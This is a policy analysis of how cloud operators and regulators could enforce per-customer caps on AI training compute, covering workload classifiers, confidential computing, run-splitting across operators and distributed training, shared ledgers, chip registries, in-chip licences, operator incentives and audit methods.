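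Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, trained standard classifiers on seven GPU readings, such as power draw and temperature. The best classifiers used a summary of each job's full recording and classified more than 95% of the test cases correctly. The best result from only one short stretch of the recording was 90%.

Heim and colleagues have reservations about using such a classifier in a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than a cloud's would be. They tested few types and sizes of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

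All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the result shows that a program can distinguish one kind of neural network from another, but not whether it can distinguish training from inference, as a training-only cap requires. The test may also have been too easy. Many jobs used several GPUs, which produced 19,481 recordings in total, and Weiss and colleagues seem to have split the recordings, not the jobs, between the classifier's training and test sets. The classifier could therefore have trained on one GPU's recording of a job and been tested on another's.

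#### Newer tests of training against inference

Two papers from 2026 address the right question. In one, Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific computing and video processing. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using only the GPU's nine built-in readings. When trained on any eight of the GPU models, it was at least 99% accurate on the ninth.

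Inference only runs data forward through a model. Training also runs a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

The classifier still makes too many mistakes to trigger penalties automatically. It caught 98.9% of the training cases but also flagged 3.06% of the non-training cases as training. If these rates held for a cloud with 10,000 jobs, 100 of them training, the classifier would catch about 99 of the 100 but also flag about 303 others, so about three in four flags would be wrong. An operator could require more certainty before flagging a job, but would then miss more training.

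Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid relying on the chip's own readings. They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't seen before.

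Training stood out mainly because the chip's power drops briefly when the software updates the model's parameters, a step limited by memory speed. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million samples a second, but accuracy barely fell when they kept only one in 256, so much cheaper equipment might be enough.

The sensor detects changes in current, not its steady level, so it can help identify the kind of work but can't measure how much a chip has done. The experiment used a single GPU that repeated one workload continuously, and the researchers made sure every training recording contained at least one complete parameter update. A real customer's chip would switch between tasks, and a five-second recording might miss the update. Installing sensors on thousands of GPUs would require physical access and probably on-site inspectors.

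Both papers also tested training jobs disguised as other workloads. Detection became less reliable for some of these jobs but improved when the classifier had been trained on similar examples, so an operator would have to keep updating the classifier. Neither paper used more than eight GPUs for one job, so it is unclear how the methods would perform on a cluster of 1,000.

Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference would miss much of the computation in reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate text for a model to learn from are doing inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as training and inference become more alike.

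### Confidential computing

Some customers don't want to rely on the operator's promise not to look at their code and data. Confidential computing uses hardware features to keep both encrypted, so that even the operator can't read them.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes confidential computing on a server with eight B200s. The customer's virtual machine has encrypted memory, and the operator never holds the keys. The connections between the processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs, are also encrypted. When the machine starts, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation. Someone elsewhere can use this record to check what is running before sending any data.

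The protection was weaker on older chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The paper also reports that only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered the H100's confidential mode for normal use at the time.

Confidential computing doesn't affect the upper bound. The operator still chooses the servers, starts the virtual machine and knows when the rental ends, and the chips have the same peak speed. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that GPUs calculated just as fast in confidential mode and used no more energy. The operator can therefore still use power readings, but not the most detailed counters, because Nvidia disables this kind of profiling in confidential mode to keep it from leaking information.

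The encryption slows communication between the GPUs. Training on all eight took 10% to 13% longer, while well-configured inference lost only 1% to 3%. If the operator counts compute at the GPUs' peak speed, a customer who trains in confidential mode gets somewhat less work from the same allowance. Asad and Grunseid measured only this slowdown and did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

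Attestation could eventually help customers prove facts about their workloads to the operator. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU signs its report with a key derived from identities built into the silicon, so the recipient can tell that a genuine Nvidia chip produced it. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could use such features to show that it ran a specific safety test or did not train on a specific dataset, without revealing anything else. Researchers have also begun work on proving how much computation a training run used.

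The most useful proof for enforcing a cap would show that a set of chips can only do inference. A regulator could examine a program for running finished models and confirm that it cannot change their parameters. The customer would run that exact program, and the hardware would sign a record showing that it had. The program would also have to refuse to load other code later, because the record covers only the software present at the start. Even then, the customer could use the model's answers to train another model elsewhere.

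Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that proofs of what a customer's chips are doing had not been fully tested in commercial use. Until such proofs work, an operator should count chips at peak speed when the customer can't prove what they are doing.

### What this means for each type of cap

A concurrency cap only requires the operator to count chips, and none of the measurements would make it more accurate. It works equally well for virtual machines, whole servers and confidential machines, and it can also cover customers' own chips if the operator has an inventory of them.

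To enforce a cumulative cap counted at peak speed, an operator also needs the number of hours and a conversion factor for each chip model. This count is just as hard for the customer to influence. Counting measured operations would be fairer, but the necessary counters are unavailable in confidential mode and untrustworthy when a customer rents a whole server.

A cap that applies only to training depends entirely on classifying workloads, and the published tests don't support relying on classification for that. Classification is more promising for checking customers who already have a higher allowance. Suppose an operator lets a company use 5,000 chips on condition that it only runs finished models. The operator knows the company's normal activity and can watch it for months. If the classifier usually flags 3% of the company's readings as training and the share rises to 40% one week, the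 operator has a good reason to ask what changed, even though any single reading could be wrong.

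## Chips the operator does not control

An operator can calculate a ceiling only for its own machines. A customer who rents from several operators can get the full allowance from each one, even if all of them apply the cap correctly. Under the example cap, a customer of k operators can hold k × 1,000 chips at once and perform up to k × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days.

The table below assumes rolling 30-day windows and a customer who uses each allowance as soon as possible and puts all the computation into one training run.

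| Operators | Chips at once | Most in 30 days (FLOP) | Day on which the run passes 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10^24 | 282 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3 × 10^24 | 94 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 5 × 10^24 | 42 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 12 |

Some customers would have more than one allowance without trying to avoid the cap. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic worked with both AWS and Google Cloud, so it would have started with two allowances under the example cap.

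A customer can also use operators in turn. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study "compute structuring", a term that comes from dividing a bank deposit into amounts too small to report. They consider splitting a run over time the easiest form, because the run hardly changes. In the example, the customer trains on 1,000 chips at one operator until the allowance runs out after 11.6 days, then copies its checkpoint to a second operator, and then to a third. By the time the third allowance runs out on day 35, the first operator's has begun to renew. Three operators are therefore enough to keep 1,000 chips running all year, performing about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, without the cumulative cap stopping the run.

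### Where else a customer can compute

A customer can get outside computation from other licensed operators, chips it is allowed to own, and foreign or undeclared facilities. The possible remedies depend on the source because different records are available for each.

Other licensed operators keep good records, but nobody adds them up across companies. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of the most advanced models. Heim and colleagues argue from the same scarcity that evading a threshold by splitting a training run would be very hard. If the threshold lies just above today's largest models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much computation, a developer would have to split its run among more than ten providers to keep every piece under the threshold. It would have to find that many with enough chips and escape notice at all of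 them.

This argument is much weaker for a low threshold. At the example cap, a run of 10^26 FLOP within 90 days would need 34 operators, but a run of 10^25 would need only four. Many more companies can supply 1,000 chips than the tens of thousands that Seferis and Fist consider.

A single cluster of the customer's own permitted chips adds little to its compute. Sixteen H100-equivalents running at peak speed for 30 days perform about 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or 4% of the example allowance. A regulator could offset this by lowering everyone's allowance to 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. But 24 such clusters would add almost a full second allowance every month. They would cost about $12 million at MIRI's estimate of $500,000 per cluster, and the owner could keep using them for years. The MIRI draft would let one company own all 24, because it treats separate clusters as one only when fast network links join them.

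A cap could close this gap by counting every chip a customer group owns beyond the first 16. A company with ten permitted clusters has 160 chips, so 144 would count. It could then rent at most 856 more, and its own chips would account for as much as 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP of its monthly allowance. Without a register of chip ownership, the operator would have to rely on the company's own declaration.

Another weakness of the 16-chip rule is that it measures only a cluster's speed, although memory also determines how large a model the cluster can train. Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, points this out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and proposes also requiring registration for clusters with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). He estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half without affecting ordinary workstations and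 single servers.

Foreign and undeclared facilities are the hardest to deal with, because neither the operator nor the regulator has records that show the most compute they could add. The operator can ask a customer about them but can't check the answer. Because caps in one country could send customers abroad, Heim and colleagues suggest that countries that control advanced chips could sell them only to countries that adopt similar oversight. They also warn that this could damage the American chip industry, and that it works only while the United States and its partners lead in making chips.

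### Whether separate sites can train one model

Splitting a training run across several sites at once requires a connection between them, unlike running it at one site after another. Until recently, this was a good reason to think that chips in different places couldn't work as one large cluster. In ordinary training, the chips combine their updates to the model after every step, and modern data centers connect their servers at 400 gigabits per second or more to make this possible.

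Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The best-known family is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Its later versions send the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips don't have to wait. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such methods often cut communication by a factor of 500.

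Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites of its own or of its suppliers, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their chips and nobody is in charge. Customer caps are designed for distributed training. In decentralised training there may be no customer to cap, because each contributor can stay far below every limit. Treating parties who agree to build one model as a single customer would cover this case, but the operator could apply that rule only if it discovered the agreement.

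Large companies already train models across multiple data centers. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances between its sites. These companies can pay for very fast long-distance links, so these examples don't show what is possible over slow ones.

The published tests over slow links have grown quickly:

- **About 10 billion parameters:** start-ups including Prime Intellect trained models of this size on GPUs on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues found that these models scored below others of similar size, and thought it unclear how much of the gap would remain, since the developers had mainly wanted to show that such training was possible.
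- **12 billion parameters:** Google trained a model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the run needed 236 times less network capacity than synchronous training and matched the quality of training at one site.
- **72.7 billion parameters:** participants who didn't have to trust one another trained Covenant-72B over the internet with about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman reports that the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, and that the model was as good as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

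Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the example cap's monthly allowance, so it is fairly direct evidence that separate sites can train one model at that scale. The evidence is less direct for larger runs, because Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

Google developed the method to make training more reliable. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes groups of chips that each train independently and send updates to a central program. The program combines the updates once enough groups have reported, so a broken chip holds up only its own group. The team simulated a system of 2.4 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year. The simulated system did useful work with 40% of its capacity when it ran as one synchronised job,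 and 86% when it was divided into 16 groups. The team physically used only about a thousand chips. Still, the simulated gain suggests that developers will keep improving such methods whether or not anyone wants to avoid a cap.

Rahman has made the most detailed estimate of what this means for compute limits. Using a simulator built from the published experiments, he concludes that a determined developer could exceed various thresholds with only clusters small enough to escape the MIRI draft's monitoring. He estimates the hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26, if the developer trains for up to two years. At 10^25 FLOP, distributing the work costs around three times as much as doing it in one place.

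The losses grow with scale, mainly because copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging many of them wastes part of the work. Small sites also limit the size of the model, so a long run gives it more training than it can use well. In Rahman's simulation, the illicit run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model about as good as an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would.

He takes his key values from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and extrapolates by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. He considers the finding that developers could cross the thresholds robust, but the exact numbers above 10^26 FLOP quite uncertain. He also assumes that the developer has enough good text to train on, which may not be true for the largest runs.

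Rahman's scenario is harder for the developer than renting from several capped operators. Under the example cap, an operator could supply up to 1,000 chips in one place, about sixty times as many as a permitted cluster. Larger sites can hold larger models, and a developer needs fewer sites, so someone who rents 1,000 chips from each of five operators would probably lose much less than the simulated developer.

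Seferis and Fist are more sceptical about decentralised training at the largest scale. They base this on tests with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and Covenant-72B is more than seventy times the size of the largest. They may still be right about the frontier, but their doubt is a weak basis for a cap near 10^24 FLOP.

Kryś and colleagues stress that these methods change where computation can happen but don't reduce the amount a model needs. A limit on a customer's total computation is therefore still meaningful if someone can add up the customer's use across all sites.

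### What the remedies can reach

The main proposals differ in which outside chips they cover.

| Remedy | Other licensed operators | Customer's own permitted chips | Foreign or undeclared facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of rates as well as totals | Yes | No | No |
| Shared ledger | Yes | Only if the customer declares them | Only if those operators join |
| Chip registry | Shows each operator's chips, not its customers | Yes | Partly, because missing chips raise questions |
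| Metered licences in the chip | Yes | Yes | Yes, for chips built with the feature |

### Reporting rates of use

Heim and colleagues want operators to track how fast a customer computes as well as how much. Suppose a developer performs a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run at one provider in nine days. The developer's total at that provider is only 10^25 FLOP, but its rate is about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, enough to finish the whole run in 90 days.

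To set a threshold for the rate, a regulator has to decide how long a developer would be prepared to train. Rahman uses a formula for the longest sensible run:

T = 1 / (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. If chips, algorithms and budgets improve quickly, a rival who starts later will overtake a very long run. At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed all three sharply, Rahman calculates about two years. Seferis and Fist add a margin to that and would set the rate so that a forbidden run takes at least three years.

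Dividing a threshold by three years gives the highest permissible rate. For 10^26 FLOP this is about 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,057 H100s at peak speed, which is close to the example concurrency cap. A customer using 1,000 chips at a time therefore needs more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, however many operators it moves between. The limit is 106 chips for 10^25 FLOP and 11 for 10^24, which is fewer than the MIRI draft lets anyone own without monitoring. Rate reports are useful for a high threshold, but for a low one they would flag nearly every customer.

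Operators could start reporting rates quickly, since billing records already contain chips and hours. The weakness is that a customer can split a run across several operators at the same time. If five operators each rent a customer 1,000 chips, each sees an acceptable rate, and only someone who receives all five reports can see that the total is 5,000.

Seferis and Fist propose that operators report large jobs to one another or to a central body, with a code in place of the customer's name. Software would add up a customer's consecutive jobs, and overlapping jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the sum or the combined rate passed a threshold, inspectors would look more closely. Disguising a job doesn't help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove computation that training needs.

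The method can fail when sites exchange almost no data, for example if a developer trains parts of a model separately and joins them at the end. Seferis and Fist know of this only from small experiments. A per-customer cap adds up all of a customer's chips, so it doesn't have this gap and nobody has to prove that two jobs belong together. But the cap needs reports on much smaller jobs than the method does. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest reporting jobs from around 10^24 FLOP, which is the example cap's whole monthly allowance.

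### A ledger that every operator queries

Reports reveal a breach only after it has happened. To prevent breaches, the operators need a shared ledger of each customer's allowance that every operator must check before handing over machines. The ledger would work across companies the way the central counter works across one operator's regions.

The ledger needs only a code for the customer group, the H100-equivalents that each operator has rented to it, and the computation the group has used or reserved in the past 30 days. It doesn't need the customer's name, the price, the location of the machines or the purpose of the work.

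Suppose a customer under the example cap holds 600 chips at operator A and asks operators B and C for 300 each at the same moment.

1. B and C each send the customer's code, the number of chips and the most those chips can compute in 24 hours, which is 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.
2. The ledger's software takes B's message first. It finds that the customer would have 900 chips and enough computation left, so it records the new chips and deducts the computation in one indivisible step. It then sends an approval.
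3. The software takes C's message. The total would now be 1,200 chips, so it refuses.
4. B renews the deduction every day for as long as the customer keeps the machines.
5. When the customer returns them, B reports this, and the software removes the 300 chips and credits the unused computation.

The indivisible step prevents B and C from spending the same allowance, but a lost connection could still cause trouble. If B stops sending messages, the software should keep counting the 300 chips and deducting for them every day until B confirms that the chips have stopped. If it released them automatically, C could rent out the same allowance while B's machines were still running. The customer might lose part of its allowance for a few hours, but that is a much smaller problem. Operators could also hold part of a customer's allowance in advance, as regions can, so that small requests don't depend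 on the connection.

The regulator would have to decide whether the ledger should include very small customers. Leaving out the lowest tier would remove most of the queries, but someone renting eight chips from each of ten operators could then perform 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days outside the ledger, a fifth of the example allowance. Including everyone is technically easy, but it would create a record of every student who rents a GPU.

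Commercial secrets are a bigger obstacle than the software. Rivals could infer from a developer's chip count that it is about to start a large training run, and several operators, including Google, compete with their own customers in AI. Heim and colleagues call for a privacy-preserving way for providers to exchange information and mention antitrust law as a concern.

The simplest protection is to send operators only a yes or a no. An operator could still work out a customer's holding to within one chip in a thousand by sending ten well-chosen requests. Each query should therefore carry the customer's digital signature, to show that the customer asked for those chips. A body with no cloud business should run the ledger and keep a log of the queries. Seferis and Fist suggest using codes instead of names, which protects small customers better than large ones, because few companies rent thousands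 of chips and people in the industry could probably guess which is which.

American law may also limit what the government can learn through such a system. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Courts might treat a cloud provider as an agent of the government if it has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers. But customers may have weaker protection for usage figures, which they have shared with the provider, than for encrypted content, which is a reason to record only chips and hours in the ledger.

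None of the proposals above includes a comparable ledger for chips, although pharmacies' shared log of cold medicine sales shows that competing sellers can check a customer's total before a sale. Seferis and Fist think most of the technical pieces are in place and that the difficulty is political, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a body and a procedure. They think providers might begin exchanging information voluntarily before then. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with structuring. A ledger covering only the largest American clouds would still be worthwhile, but customers could avoid it by renting from an operator that hasn't joined.

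### Chip registries

A registry records who owns chips, rather than who rents them as a ledger does. Owners would report when they bought, sold, moved or scrapped an advanced chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists an international registry among its proposals for giving governments a better view of AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues would combine a registry with a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the chip since it left the factory.

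For a customer cap, a registry would replace the customer's own declaration of its permitted clusters. If company X has 24 clusters of 16 chips under the names of six subsidiaries, the registry would show 384 chips in one group, and the regulator could count 368 of them toward the cap. Heim and colleagues also suggest using the registry to check that operators themselves have declared all their chips.

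Registration works better for new chips than for old ones. Very few companies make advanced chips, so Scher and colleagues would track new ones from production. To find those already sold, they would combine mandatory reporting with sales records, power monitoring, inspections and intelligence work. Chips that the search misses remain useful for years, and low-communication training can combine old and new chips in one run. A developer could therefore add unregistered chips to registered ones and pass a threshold without the regulator noticing.

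Rahman still considers a registry one of the best measures against distributed training. Such training is less efficient, so a developer needs more chips, and more chips are harder to hide. He rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and other private groups, and moderately effective against governments.

A location check would test whether a registered chip is where its owner claims. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. A slow reply proves little, because a bad connection also causes delay. Rahman notes that current chips don't have this function and that many can't get it through an update.

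People may be a better source of information about undeclared facilities than machines. A developer with hundreds of small sites has to pay many people to install and maintain them, and any of these workers could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Rahman reports that the Senate has passed a bill to do the same for violations of chip export controls. Such a program works with today's chips, but it can do little to reach people who work for a foreign government.

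### Limits built into the chip

Metered licences like those Aguirre suggests would build the cap into the hardware, since a chip whose licence ran out would stop working until its owner renewed the licence. In one version, offline licensing, each licence covers a limited time or amount of computation. The chip checks the issuer's digital signature itself, so it doesn't need a permanent connection.

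Combined with a ledger, this could cover chips that no licensed operator controls. A day's licence for 16 H100s would allow about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, and the issuer would deduct that amount from the owner's allowance. The issuer would have to add up each owner's licences, because an owner could get around per-chip limits by splitting a run across chips. The same system would cover a data center in a country without caps, as long as its chips had the feature and the issuer knew who was using them.

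A related idea is to limit which chips can communicate. *Keep the Future Human* describes a hardware-enforced list of the other chips each chip may connect to. Rahman expects a similar mechanism to block the communication that distributed training needs. This seems optimistic, because the mechanism he describes restricts fast connections, which low-communication training is designed to do without. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Al Ramiah and colleagues call the value of network restrictions "increasingly questionable" for this reason.

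Views on readiness differ. Aguirre claims in Keep the Future Human that the relevant chips already have the hardware features needed for a first version, and points to phones that accept only approved software and become useless to a thief. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that mechanisms requiring hardware changes, in particular, are not ready for use. Rahman writes that offline licensing does not exist on current hardware. These claims are partly compatible, because a chip can have secure keys and signed software but no licence meter that withstands an owner trying to break it. Regulators should probably plan for years of chips without meters, and for a long period in which metered and unmetered chips are both in use.

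Meters would also give whoever issues the licences a great deal of power. An issuer could shut down a hospital's or a foreign government's computers by refusing a renewal, and a fault in its systems could do the same. Longer licences reduce this danger but make the cap looser. With a 30-day licence, an owner who broke the rules on the first day could continue for another 29, and 1,000 chips could perform 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. A one-day licence would limit this to 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but a failure at the issuer could stop chips around the world within a day.

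## Whether operators would enforce the cap

Until chips can meter their own use, a cap works only if operators refuse to rent more chips to their largest customers, who are willing to pay for them. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the operator and the AI developer are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from fast progress.

### What the largest customers are worth

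OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter ending 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this is more than Microsoft made from any one of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows PC licences and Surface devices. Part of the money is a share of OpenAI's sales and the rest pays for cloud services. Microsoft doesn't publish the split, according to *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (Infobae, 2026). A cap on OpenAI would directly reduce the cloud payments and, if it slowed OpenAI's growth, the revenue share too.

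OpenAI accounts for a larger share of Microsoft's backlog, the value of signed contracts that Microsoft has yet to deliver. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that its commercial backlog had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. The total a year earlier was therefore about $368 billion. Even if none of that came from OpenAI, other customers' contracts would now total only about $461 billion, which leaves at least $217 billion, or nearly a third of the backlog, for OpenAI.

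Microsoft stressed on the same call that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers other than the leading model developers. Its AI business is less diverse. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an estimate, based on Microsoft's filings, that about 70% of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI. Microsoft could lose OpenAI and remain very profitable, but the managers who run its AI business would lose most of their sales.

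Smaller clouds have less room to enforce a cap. CoreWeave had a backlog of $132.5 billion at the end of September, according to CoreWeave (2026). On its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company said ten customers had each committed at least $1 billion. Meta's new $21 billion commitment in March was about a fifth of the backlog at the time. CoreWeave has about $47 billion of debt, and its interest costs last quarter were four times its operating income, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

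CoreWeave's customers also help to finance it. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, calculates that customers' advance payments exceeded the company's operating cash flow that quarter. If a cap forced CoreWeave to refund prepaid time, it would have to find the money while already spending $7.5 billion a quarter more than it takes in. Oracle has a similar problem on a larger scale. It planned to raise $50 billion in stock and debt to finance a $300 billion deal with OpenAI, according to TechTarget's *Cloud infrastructure suffers AI growing pains*. It would still owe its lenders if a cap kept OpenAI from using the capacity.

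Shareholdings add to the conflict. By September 2026, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24%, just below the 25% at which the customer-group definition suggested earlier would presume the two to be one customer. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of that month. Microsoft booked a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic in one quarter, and Nvidia owns close to 13% of CoreWeave, according to Fortune (2026).

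Microsoft also competes with the developers it invests in. It trains its own family of models, MAI, and wants them to come close to the leading models within three to six months of those models' release, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. An operator in this position has a motive to be lenient with a developer as its partner and a motive to be strict with the same developer as its rival.

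### Evidence that operators can refuse

In 2026 Google limited how much Meta could use its Gemini models, according to a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. Meta used Gemini for tasks including coding, customer service and detecting scams. Engadget's *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots* adds that Google warned Meta in March that Google's capacity was limited, and Meta then asked employees to use tokens more efficiently. The shortage delayed some of Meta's internal projects and affected other Google customers, according to Business Today.

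The episode is good evidence that a cloud company can hold even one of the world's richest companies to a limit, but weak evidence that it would enforce a legal cap. Google didn't have enough computing power to serve Meta in full, so the refusal cost it little. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. A legal cap would require Google to refuse Meta even while suitable chips stood idle. The limit also applied to a finished model that Google sells by the token, so Google didn't have to take servers away from anyone.

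Other operators also ration capacity. AWS said in February 2026 that it had sold out of servers with Nvidia's old A100 chips, and Microsoft has more demand for Azure than it can supply. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back.

Enforcing a cap costs an operator less during a chip shortage, because it can rent the chips it withholds to other waiting customers. Enforcement would cost more once supply caught up with demand. Even in the current shortage, waiting customers would not replace the largest contracts. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and few other customers could make such a commitment.

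American drug distributors are a discouraging precedent. The law requires them to identify and report suspicious orders of controlled drugs such as opioids, although they earn money on every order. McKesson, one of the largest, paid about $13 million in 2008 to settle allegations that it had failed to do so, and $150 million in 2017 over similar allegations. The Justice Department said that McKesson had processed more than 1.6 million orders in Colorado in five years and reported 16 as suspicious. Distributors had to judge which orders were suspicious. Violations of a compute cap should be easier to prove because the cap is a number, though someone outside the company would still have to look for them.

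### Checking the operator

Heim and colleagues propose spot checks, licences for operators and a scheme for whistleblowers. To verify a cap, an inspector needs to find out whether the operator's records are complete and name the right customers, and whether the software refuses requests above the limit.

The records can start with a tamper-evident log. Each time the operator gives a customer machines or takes them back, its software records the customer's code, the number and type of chips, and the time. It then calculates a fingerprint, a short number that depends on the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry would change every fingerprint after it. If the operator sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator every hour, it can't change earlier entries without the regulator noticing, and the regulator learns nothing about customers from the fingerprint. Web browsers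 such as Chrome already rely on similar public logs to expose improperly issued website certificates.

A log can prove that nobody changed an entry later, but the entry may have been false from the start. Inspectors therefore have to compare the log with physical evidence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency compares a nuclear plant's accounts with the material its inspectors measure.

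Suppose the operator with 200,000 chips from the earlier example lists 20,000 of them as idle. The inspector first compares the 200,000 with the chip registry and a count on site, then checks the site's electricity use. With eight chips to a server and 10 kilowatts per busy server, the whole site would draw up to 250 megawatts. Assume that an idle server draws a quarter as much as a busy one. If all 20,000 chips listed as idle were working, the site would draw about 19 megawatts more than if the log were accurate, which a meter should show.

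If an operator secretly gave only 1,000 chips to a favoured customer, the building's power draw would differ by about 0.9 megawatts, less than half a percent of the total. Changes in workload or the weather could easily hide a difference that small. Inspectors would need meters on each row of servers, not only at the building's connection to the grid.

An auditor also can't tell from power readings who is using a busy server, so an operator could record a large customer's chips under the names of several small ones. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by asking a company's customers directly to confirm their balances. Small cloud customers would have a reason to answer, since someone else's chips on their accounts would use up their allowances. The check fails if the operator invents the small customers, so the auditor also has to verify the identities of a sample of them.

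US law already requires banks to arrange independent tests of their anti-money-laundering controls, and cloud companies hire outside auditors to review their security. An auditor hired by the operator has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should choose the auditor and bill the operator.

A regulator could check the software by sending test requests. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly sends minors into shops to try to buy tobacco, and fines shops that repeatedly sell to them. A regulator could rent 900 H100s under a properly verified company name and then ask for 200 more, which the operator should refuse. Other tests could send requests to two regions at once, or go through a sister company or a reseller. Holding 900 chips for an hour would cost about $4,500 at $5 per chip-hour, so the regulator could run such tests often.

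An undercover customer can test only how the operator treats customers it doesn't know, because a regulator can't pose as a company like OpenAI. The auditor therefore has to examine the records of the largest customers one by one, including any manual changes to their limits.

A penalty in proportion to the excess removes the profit from renting too much. The European Union's carbon market charges companies €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne they emit without an allowance, and they still have to hand over the missing allowances. For compute, the smallest penalty that deters is

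penalty per excess chip-hour = operator's gain per chip-hour / chance of detection

Suppose an operator gains $5 per chip-hour from a violation and inspectors find one violation in five. The penalty has to be at least $25 per chip-hour to cancel the expected gain. An operator that lets a customer exceed its cap by 3,000 chips for 30 days would earn $10.8 million and, if caught, owe $54 million.

This formula understates the gain when the operator owns part of the customer or expects years of further orders. Revoking the operator's licence would be a much stronger threat but not a very believable one, because hospitals and banks run on the same cloud. Heim and colleagues also mention making access to the newest chips conditional on compliance. Stopping deliveries for a few months would hurt the operator while leaving existing services running. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital investment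 in the quarter to September, about three-quarters of it on short-lived equipment, mainly processors.

| Check | What it could find | What it would miss | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Entries changed afterwards | Entries that were false from the start | Website certificates |
| Chip counts and power readings | Undeclared chips, "idle" chips at work | Chips under the wrong customer's name | Nuclear safeguards |
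| Outside audit with customer confirmations | Wrong names, manual changes to limits | Collusion with convincing false customers | Banks, company accounts |
| Test requests | Software that approves too much | Favours to well-known customers | Tobacco sales |
| Penalty per excess chip-hour | Not applicable | Gains from shares and future orders | EU carbon market |

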